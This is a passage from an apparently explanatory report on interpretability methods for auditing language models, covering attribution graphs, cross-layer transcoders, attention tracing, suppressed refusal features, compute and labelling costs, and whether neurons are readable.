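Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The matrix $A$ now stands for these scaled edges. Its square $A^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the total influence of each node on every other:

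$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The infinite sum has this simple form because edges only run forwards, so paths cannot loop.

For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to name the capital of Texas. The output "Austin" gets 70% of its input from an Austin feature, which promotes that word, and 30% directly from a Texas feature. The Austin feature gets 60% of its input from the Texas feature and 40% from a feature for capitals. The Texas feature's influence on the output is then 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.72, slightly more than the Austin feature's 0.70. The Texas feature's direct edge accounts for only 0.30 of its influence.

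By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. The thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and they greatly affect the size of the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%.

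Taking absolute values also hides cancellation. Two strong paths with opposite signs both count as influential even if together they change nothing. An auditor therefore can't assume that removing a node with a high influence score would have a large effect.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". A model could reach this answer in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

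The pruned graph is still too large to take in at once, so the researchers labelled its features and grouped similar ones by hand into "supernodes". They labelled each feature mainly from the texts that activate it and the output tokens it promotes. In the resulting diagram, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of the right answer. There are also shortcut paths that skip Texas, so Haiku appears to use both methods at once.

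Labelling and grouping features also introduce errors. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Addition is unusual because they could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. They have no such check for a feature that seems to represent, say, harmful requests. They also tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none covered every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce the manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to a model that also processes images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

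Because the graph describes the stand-in, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They set the features in one group to a negative multiple of their normal activation, then ran the rest of the model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, Haiku gave answers that were not capitals.

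In these experiments, the researchers hold all MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer to avoid counting a feature's effect more than once, and they also freeze the attention patterns. Under these conditions, the arithmetic that produced a direct edge almost guarantees that the experiment will confirm it. The weakening of the Texas group is therefore poor evidence. The changes in Haiku's answers are much better evidence because they depend on layers that the researchers left free to change.

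In the most convincing test, the researchers suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on a group of California features that Haiku had used to reach "Sacramento" on a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required stronger activations. A purely memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain these results. In a replication by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found the same two-step route, again with shortcuts, in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google.

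Error nodes can prevent such an analysis because they feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a request for malicious code that was written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not determine what triggered the refusal. They suspect the CLT did badly because it had seen little text like this in training. That is a problem for auditors, who often need to know how a model handles strange inputs.

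### Why a head attends where it does

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which indicates that Haiku wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it chose that word over the others in the text. Earlier work on much smaller models had answered this question with induction heads, which look for a previous occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it.

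The gap is more serious when researchers don't already know the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Lieberum and colleagues also failed to find this step in Chinchilla. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where the missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

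Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, the one it attends from (the query) and the one it attends to (the key). If SAEs break both streams into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

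$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms for biases and SAE errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of the query and key features, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A large positive term means this pair of features increases the head's attention to that position.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is impractical in a CLT graph, because an edge that spans many layers can pass through a different head, or none, at each layer. With 64 heads per layer, an edge across ten layers has $65^{10}$ possible routes, more than a quintillion, without counting the positions it could pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge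 can then pass through at most one head in sequence, and the method records how much each head contributes to it.

For "Aunt Sally", the researchers recovered both parts of the mechanism that makes Haiku repeat "Sally" after a second "Aunt". One set of heads attends from a first name to a title just before it, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

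The researchers had to alter about 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this result. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads, probably because those heads otherwise compensate, like the backup heads in GPT-2. They did not examine how the model uses word order, which would matter if the text mentioned several aunts.

On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features were active on the text of option B. The relevant heads generally tend to attend to such features, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed Haiku's choice. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain what activated the features, because error nodes blocked the trace. They could therefore explain how Haiku chose the letter, but not fully how it recognized the right date.

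The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend strongly if the two concepts fit together, and others if they clash. The model doesn't seem to retrieve the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. An auditor who assumed that the model first works out the correct colour or sum would have looked for the wrong circuit.

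However, the method needs an SAE at every layer and loses the exact linearity that was the main attraction of transcoders. Without transcoders to replace the MLP layers, the edges through those layers are gradient estimates again, and may hold only very close to the original prompt. The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. If 200 features are active at each position, each head has 40,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. And since the softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, explaining why a head attended to one word may require knowing why it gave little attention to another. The method calculates the relevant scores, but a person still has to find the ones that mattered.

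A 2026 successor keeps the transcoders and replaces the attention layers too. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has combined transcoders with Lorsa, a design from *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). One attention head may do several jobs, just as a neuron can mix several concepts, and several heads may share one job. He and colleagues therefore train a much larger set of simple heads to imitate each attention layer, with only a few active on any token. Each simple head writes in a single direction, so a researcher can label it like a feature. OpenMOSS's graphs, including a new version of the Dallas one, show which pairs of features caused each of these heads to attend where it did.

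This means training a second set of dictionaries, each with its own reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues had tried another kind of replacement for attention layers but dropped it because the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. The public OpenMOSS graphs are for Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the approach avoids this problem in a much larger one.

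### Features that the model has switched off

Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, and nearly all features are inactive on a given prompt. This is usually harmless, because most features are irrelevant to the prompt. But sometimes a feature is inactive because other features are suppressing it, and the model would have behaved differently without that suppression.

An attribution graph may omit features that were suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they studied why Haiku invents facts. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it had no record of a sports figure by that name. This reply came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and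 Haiku answered "Basketball". An ordinary graph of the word "Basketball" would show the route from Jordan to the sport but might not show the suppressed "can't answer" features.

The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. In the Batkin example, activating these features made Haiku name a sport, in one case chess.

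The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The example is still relevant to auditing because many safety failures also involve a mechanism that failed to activate. To explain why a model complied with a request it should have refused, an auditor has to find the refusal mechanism that stayed inactive.

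An auditor can add an inactive feature to an attribution graph and trace what is suppressing it, but must first know which feature to add. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing a prompt containing a known name with one containing an unknown name, and focusing on features active in at least one of the two. This approach relies on matched prompts, which attribution graphs were supposed to make unnecessary. It works when the auditor already suspects what is missing, but is much less useful in a search for unknown problems.

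Looking at the connections between all features, regardless of the prompt, doesn't solve this either. Superposition creates huge numbers of accidental connections, and the natural way to filter them out is to keep only those between features that are often active together. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the filter removes the connection the auditor needs.

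Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off each active feature in turn and noting which inactive ones come on. For a 20-token prompt on Haiku, that would take about 4,700 extra runs. It would also miss any feature that two others suppress independently, since switching off one would leave the other still suppressing it.

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) presents a method specifically for refusals that takes less compute. It scores a feature by multiplying how strongly the input pushes it to activate, how strongly other active features suppress it, and how often removing it stops the model from refusing. Testing every feature this way would be impractical, so the method first uses stored activations to narrow hundreds of thousands of features to 50 candidates per model, which takes a few minutes. In five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, most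 of the candidates affected at least some refusals.

This only partly solves the problem. The filter selects features that are more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones, so it needs a large set of labelled prompts and cannot find a feature that never activates on any of them. The suppression score counts only direct connections through the residual stream and leaves out suppression that attention heads carry from other positions. Because the score measures refusals, an auditor checking a different safeguard would have to define a new measure and gather new prompts.

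## The cost of analysing a frontier model: computing, storage and human time

Analysing a frontier model with attribution graphs has a one-off cost for each model and a further cost for each prompt. Before the first graph, someone has to record the model's activations on billions of tokens, train a dictionary of features (SAEs or transcoders) on them, and label the features. Most of the cost of this preparation is computing. Each prompt then needs its own graph, someone to read it, and experiments on the original model to test their interpretation, and most of the cost at this stage is people's time.

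### Training the dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the computation needed to train CLTs on two open Google models. For Gemma 2 2B, a CLT with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would need $3.8\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, or about 210 hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. For Gemma 2 9B, a CLT with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens would need $6.9\times10^{21}$ operations, or 3,844 H100-hours. Both time estimates assume that the chip runs at half its maximum speed.

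A common rule of thumb roughly reproduces both numbers. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A CLT feature has one encoder vector and one decoder vector for each layer it writes to, which is $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors on average in a model with $L$ layers. With $N$ features in total, a residual stream of width $d$ and $T$ training tokens, the number of parameters $P$ and of operations $C$ are

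$$P = N d\left(1+\frac{L+1}{2}\right), \qquad C = 6\,P\,T$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers of width 2,304, so its CLT would have 67 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the model itself. The rule gives $4.0\times10^{20}$ operations. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers of width 3,584, which gives 403 billion parameters and $7.3\times10^{21}$ operations. Both results are about 5% above Anthropic's estimates.

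Real training runs can take much longer than the rule predicts. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, using 300 million tokens. This took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours, while the rule gives only 20 H100-hours at Anthropic's assumed speed. This is a single run, but it suggests that a team without a large lab's engineering could pay several times the theoretical price.

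### Extrapolating to a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the dimensions of their frontier models, so an estimate has to rest on assumptions. The one below uses the hypothetical 100-layer model from the discussion of patching, and assumes that:

- each layer has a width of 16,384 and standard proportions, which gives the model about 320 billion parameters;
- the smallest dictionary has 30 million features and 16 billion training tokens, like the largest CLT for Haiku, and larger ones get proportionally more tokens;
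- the chips are H100s at half their maximum speed, or $1.8\times10^{18}$ operations an hour, and process every feature on every token;
- an H100 costs 2.74 dollars an hour.

An H100 GPU rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to an index of actual rentals reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. At the upper end, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

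| Features | Training tokens | CLT parameters | H100-hours | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 16 billion | 25 trillion | 1.35 million | 3.7 million |
| 100 million | 53 billion | 84 trillion | 15 million | 41 million |
| 1 billion | 533 billion | 844 trillion | 1.5 billion | 4.1 billion |

At Nebius's price, the smallest dictionary would cost 6.1 million dollars. The cost grows with the square of the number of features, because a larger dictionary has more parameters and needs more training tokens. The costs in the last two rows are probably somewhat too high, since Ameisen and colleagues increased the amount of training slightly more slowly than the number of features.

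If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, then by the same rule the smallest dictionary would need 8% as much computing as the model's training, the middle one almost as much, and the largest 93 times as much. A large developer could easily afford a dictionary the size of Haiku's, but if Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, one complete enough to show that something is absent looks unaffordable with this method.

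The cost of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) depends on the model's depth and width, and only indirectly on its parameter count. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters but only 61 layers of width 7,168, because it divides each MLP layer into many "experts" and uses a few of them per token. A CLT with 30 million features would cost about 1 million dollars for Kimi K2, but it is unclear whether that many features would adequately describe all the experts.

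### Sparse kernels and per-layer transcoders

Nearly all of the arithmetic in these estimates is multiplication by zero, because only a few hundred features are active on a token but ordinary GPU routines multiply every feature's decoder vectors by its activation. Ameisen and colleagues calculated that sparse kernels, which skip the inactive features, could cut the number of operations by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For the hypothetical model, that maximum is a factor of 50, which would reduce the cost of the smallest dictionary from $3.7 million to $74,000.

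They had not tried this. Their training method also adjusts features that are inactive on a token, and sparse kernels would prevent that, but they thought it plausible that this would do no harm.

Sparse kernels have helped some later projects more than others. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, for which sparse kernels made the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Draye and colleagues found that, for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream, their sparse routine was faster only when no more than about 100 features were active per token. Their Llama run reached that level about a third of the way through. If the first third of training has to use ordinary routines, the total saving cannot exceed a factor of three.

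Sparse kernels also don't reduce the memory needed. At two bytes per parameter, the 25 trillion parameters of the smallest dictionary would fill more than 600 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Training must also store gradients and running averages, and at a typical 16 bytes per parameter it would need about 5,000 chips. On that many chips, the sparse arithmetic would take less than six hours. Moving data between the chips and reading it from disk would probably take longer, so the actual cost could be well above 74,000 dollars.

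McDougall and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by splitting the decoder weights across many devices. They also initialised their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones, leaving out features that repeated a concept from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the other three, which have up to 27 billion parameters, they trained a separate transcoder for each layer and dictionaries that span four selected layers.

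Per-layer transcoders are the obvious cheaper alternative to a CLT. With 30 million features and ordinary routines, they would cost 144,000 dollars for the hypothetical model, about a 26th of the price of the CLT. But they need more features to perform as well. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two at equal training cost, CLTs were better on some measures and about as good on others. Graphs from per-layer transcoders are also longer, so the extra human work offsets part of the saving on computing. Methods that use the model's own neurons avoid the training cost.

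### Collecting and storing activations

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, which would have taken about a year to collect at 100 tokens a second.

Goodfire's engineers instead modified SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a model efficiently for many users). Such servers gain speed partly by cutting long documents into chunks, merging tokens from unrelated requests into one batch and dividing the model among several chips. The engineers therefore had to record where each activation came from and reassemble the documents afterwards. They also copied the activations into a temporary buffer before saving them, so that the model did not have to wait for the disk.

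Each group of eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten groups finished in six hours. At the H100 price, this is about 1,300 dollars of GPU time. The compressed activations took up 33 terabytes. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used its features to steer the model's reasoning on a problem. This shows that a dictionary can be built for one layer of a model this large, but an attribution graph needs dictionaries for every layer.

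Storage becomes a serious problem for a CLT, which has to learn from the input and output of every MLP layer. For the hypothetical model, that means 200 vectors per token. At two bytes per number, the vectors for 16 billion tokens would take up 105 petabytes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2, whose dictionaries have over a trillion parameters in total. The smallest CLT in the table would have about 25 times as many parameters.

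Compression helps somewhat. Draye and colleagues cut the activations for their Llama run from about 20 terabytes to 4 by rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result, though the rounding caused a reconstruction error of 12.5%. The activations could also be collected in portions, with each portion deleted after training on it. Running the hypothetical model on 16 billion tokens would cost only about 16,000 dollars, so even repeating some of the work would be cheap compared with training a CLT by ordinary means. The portions would have to be large so that tokens could be shuffled within them, because Ameisen and colleagues got much worse results without shuffling.

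A new model needs a new dictionary, but it doesn't always have to be trained from scratch. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues continued training the underlying models' dictionaries on chat responses, which was faster than starting over. A developer that audits several versions of one model could do the same.

### Labelling millions of features

Language models can now label features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to read the 40 texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a description, then uses the smaller GPT-5 mini to test the description on other texts. Both steps together cost about 2.35 cents per feature. At that price, labelling 30 million features would cost $705,000, and labelling a billion would cost $23.5 million.

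Most of these labels would never be used, so Chen and colleagues first select the features that matter for a task. They tested this on 2,000 prompts of the Mary and John type. Keeping the 100 most influential features on each prompt left about 4,400 different features in Llama-3.2-1B, because the same ones recurred across prompts. Labelling them cost $103, compared with about $12,300 for all 524,288 features in the dictionary. An audit would save less, since its prompts would vary more than sentences built from templates.

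A small selection of features also leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. On the Mary and John task, increasing the selection from 100 features per prompt to 800 raised the circuit's faithfulness from 35% to 76%, but it also raised the maximum labelling cost per prompt from 2.35 dollars to almost 19. In one case, cutting the selection from 100 features to 50 removed a feature that responds to the "and" between two names, which would have made the circuit less complete and harder to understand.

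Chen and colleagues scored the labels in three ways, each on a scale where 1 is best. For clarity, GPT-5 mini uses only the label to write some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not, and the score measures how well the feature separates them. Purity measures how well the label picks out the real texts that activate the feature strongly. Responsiveness measures how reliably real texts that fit the label activate the feature. These are the scores of the best selection method on a task about completing Python documentation:

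| Model and features kept per prompt | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 50 features | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 100 features | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 50 features | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 100 features | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The labels were worse for the larger selections, which include less influential features. This is a problem for auditors, who need the larger selections to explain more of the behaviour.

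None of these scores is an error rate. A low purity score may mean that the label is wrong, or that the feature responds to several unrelated things and no short label would fit. The tests also assess each feature separately, which provides little evidence of how well a set of features works together as a circuit, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

Human labels are not a reliable standard for comparison either. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes even when labelling features involved in addition, and they expected it to be much harder to tell apart "dozens of gradations of refusal features", as a safety auditor would want to do.

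### Software and chips for a single graph

Once a dictionary exists, computing a graph is fast. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, it took a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers used existing per-layer transcoders and kept the 7,500 most influential features. Running all the paper's experiments would take about a day on a single Nvidia H200 GPU and about 3 terabytes of disk space.

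Much of the software is free. Circuit-Tracer, the library behind these graphs, also runs the follow-up experiments. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing features and graphs. Draye and colleagues note that Anthropic has not released its code for training CLTs, and built CLT-Forge to combine training, labelling and graphs in one open package. Outsiders still depend on someone else for trained transcoders, which are the expensive part. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* attributes the scarcity of large-scale work on feature circuits to the lack of open transcoders for large models. For a closed model, an outside auditor cannot train transcoders without access to the model's activations.

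The cost of a graph rises quickly with the length of the prompt. A longer prompt has more active features, each of which needs its own backward pass, and each pass takes more computation. Suppose 235 features are active per token, as in Haiku, and a pass takes two operations per parameter per token. For the hypothetical model, a graph of a 20-token prompt would take two minutes of H100 time and cost 9 cents. A graph would cost about $230 at 1,000 tokens and about $23,000 at 10,000 tokens.

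Limiting the graph to 7,500 features, as the Qwen-3 researchers did, would reduce the cost for a 10,000-token prompt to about 74 dollars. But these would be only 0.3% of the features active on the prompt. They may well include the most important ones, but an auditor would have no explanation of what the rest were doing. Prompts of 10,000 tokens are normal for AI agents, whose instructions, files and earlier actions all remain in the text they process.

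Testing the graph with interventions adds little computing. Ameisen and colleagues usually repeat an intervention at different layers and choose the layer where it has the largest effect. For ten groups of features and 100 layers, this takes 1,000 forward passes, compared with 4,700 backward passes to build the graph for a 20-token prompt.

### Who reads the graph?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding a circuit takes a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. If a researcher costs 100 dollars an hour and needs three hours to read a graph, the reading costs 300 dollars, more than 3,000 times the cost of computing the graph. At that rate, a thousand graphs would take one person about 1.7 years of full-time work. The number of graphs an audit would need depends on what it has to establish.

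The work is slow because a pruned graph still often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and because features are narrower than the concepts a reader is looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "during" feature responded to only some of the prompts, so a person has to recognise that these features belong together. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew, so a larger CLT may explain more of the model but take longer to read.

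Automation has mainly sped up the first part of this work. Chen and colleagues' software took about 24 hours on one mid-range GPU to select the important features for 2,000 prompts, or 43 seconds per prompt, and the labels then cost at most a few dollars each time. So a researcher can start with a short list of labelled features instead of thousands of unlabelled ones. People still do most of the work of grouping the features, interpreting the graph and designing experiments that could prove the explanation wrong.

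In March 2025, Anthropic suggested that AI assistance might be needed to analyse reasoning that runs to thousands of words. Models have since become far more capable, and an AI agent could probably read a graph for much less than 300 dollars. It is harder to know when the agent's explanation is wrong. Label scores are not enough, because every label in a graph can be accurate while the explanation that connects them is false. A better measure would be how often the agent's explanation correctly predicts the result of an experiment the agent has not seen. Until the error rate on such predictions is known to be low, a person has to check each explanation, and the saving is only the difference between checking an explanation and reading the graph from scratch.

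## Using neurons or sparse weights instead of trained dictionaries

The dictionary is the largest fixed cost of an attribution graph and the source of its error nodes. Researchers train one because they expect the model's own neurons to mix unrelated concepts. If most neurons are readable, an auditor could trace circuits through them directly, which would save about 3.7 million dollars on the hypothetical 100-layer model. A second proposal is to train models with very few connections, and a third is to split an existing model's weights into simple pieces. Using neurons looks the most promising, although most of the evidence from very large models is about single neurons, not circuits.

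### Circuits made of neurons

In 2025 the evidence favoured dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than a baseline that kept only the neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that it would be more informative to run the same tracing algorithm on neurons instead of transcoder features. A very active neuron may have little effect on the output, so a threshold on activation can keep neurons that matter little and drop ones that matter more.

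Arora and colleagues also found a problem with earlier comparisons of neurons and SAE features, which used the individual numbers that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. Each of those numbers blends all the layer's neurons. When the researchers used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

To rank the neurons, they used a method called RelP. Like an attribution graph, it freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values on the prompt, but it leaves the original MLP layers in place. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input $x$ by $\sigma(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, and RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant. The score of a neuron $v$ is

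$$\big(v(x)-v(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{frozen}},x)}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ the matched prompt and $m$ the metric.

RelP also needs a rule for multiplication, because in Llama and many other recent models each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a "gate" and an "up" value. If these are 3 and 4, the activation is 12. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, twice the activation, so RelP halves the gradients. RelP takes one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients in the same tests took ten.

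The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with about 459,000 neurons. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four tasks and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the behaviour when the researchers set the rest to their average activations, and removing those 200 eliminated almost all of it. SAE features gave circuits of similar size. Few neurons were needed, but they did not do the task alone, because the attention heads kept running throughout.

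Neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers ranked them without matched sentences, which auditors often lack. But starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, far more than anyone could read.

The researchers then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama. RelP selected 257 neurons, from which they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

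This is good evidence that those neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the six groups are the whole mechanism. The researchers hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the selected neurons and set the strength of each intervention separately. One of the six groups, "state", had no effect on the top answer.

Language models wrote the neuron descriptions automatically in an earlier project by Choi and colleagues. Some descriptions fit the circuit poorly. One "say Austin" neuron has a description about words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

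Labelling would also cost less. The hypothetical model has about 6.6 million neurons, and describing them all at Chen and colleagues' price of 2.35 cents each would cost 154,000 dollars, compared with 705,000 dollars for a dictionary of 30 million features. The cost for neurons doubles if each one needs separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations.

The circuit would be no easier to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Because RelP freezes attention, an auditor also can't see why a head attended where it did, as with attribution graphs. They tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, although the method should suit larger ones because it needs no dictionary in memory.

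### Are most neurons readable?

The belief that neurons mix unrelated concepts rests partly on one famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image model that Google released in 2014. The neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in 2020 Nick Cammarata helped present it as a case of arbitrary mixing. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, that he and his colleagues misread it. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

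He attributes most other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its original pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated patterns.

Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron have a connection that the observer misses. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, a neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

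The essay's best controlled evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the model's size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He concludes that the original architecture, rather than a shortage of neurons, had made them hard to interpret. This is a strong argument about one family of image models, but it doesn't show that language models never pack unrelated concepts together.

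For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron that multiplies two numbers can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and it writes in opposite directions in the two cases, so the audit counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

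The 90% figure is a share of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and those two functions could still differ. Nobody yet understands 2% to 4% of poles, which is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles in Qwen3-32B, a model with about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles.

The results also depend on how much of a neuron's activity the researcher examines. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as related to the main topic, while a stricter judge might count them as a second function. He says the number shifts with such choices and warns against treating it as precise.

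### Two figures for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of them in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, since the margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points.

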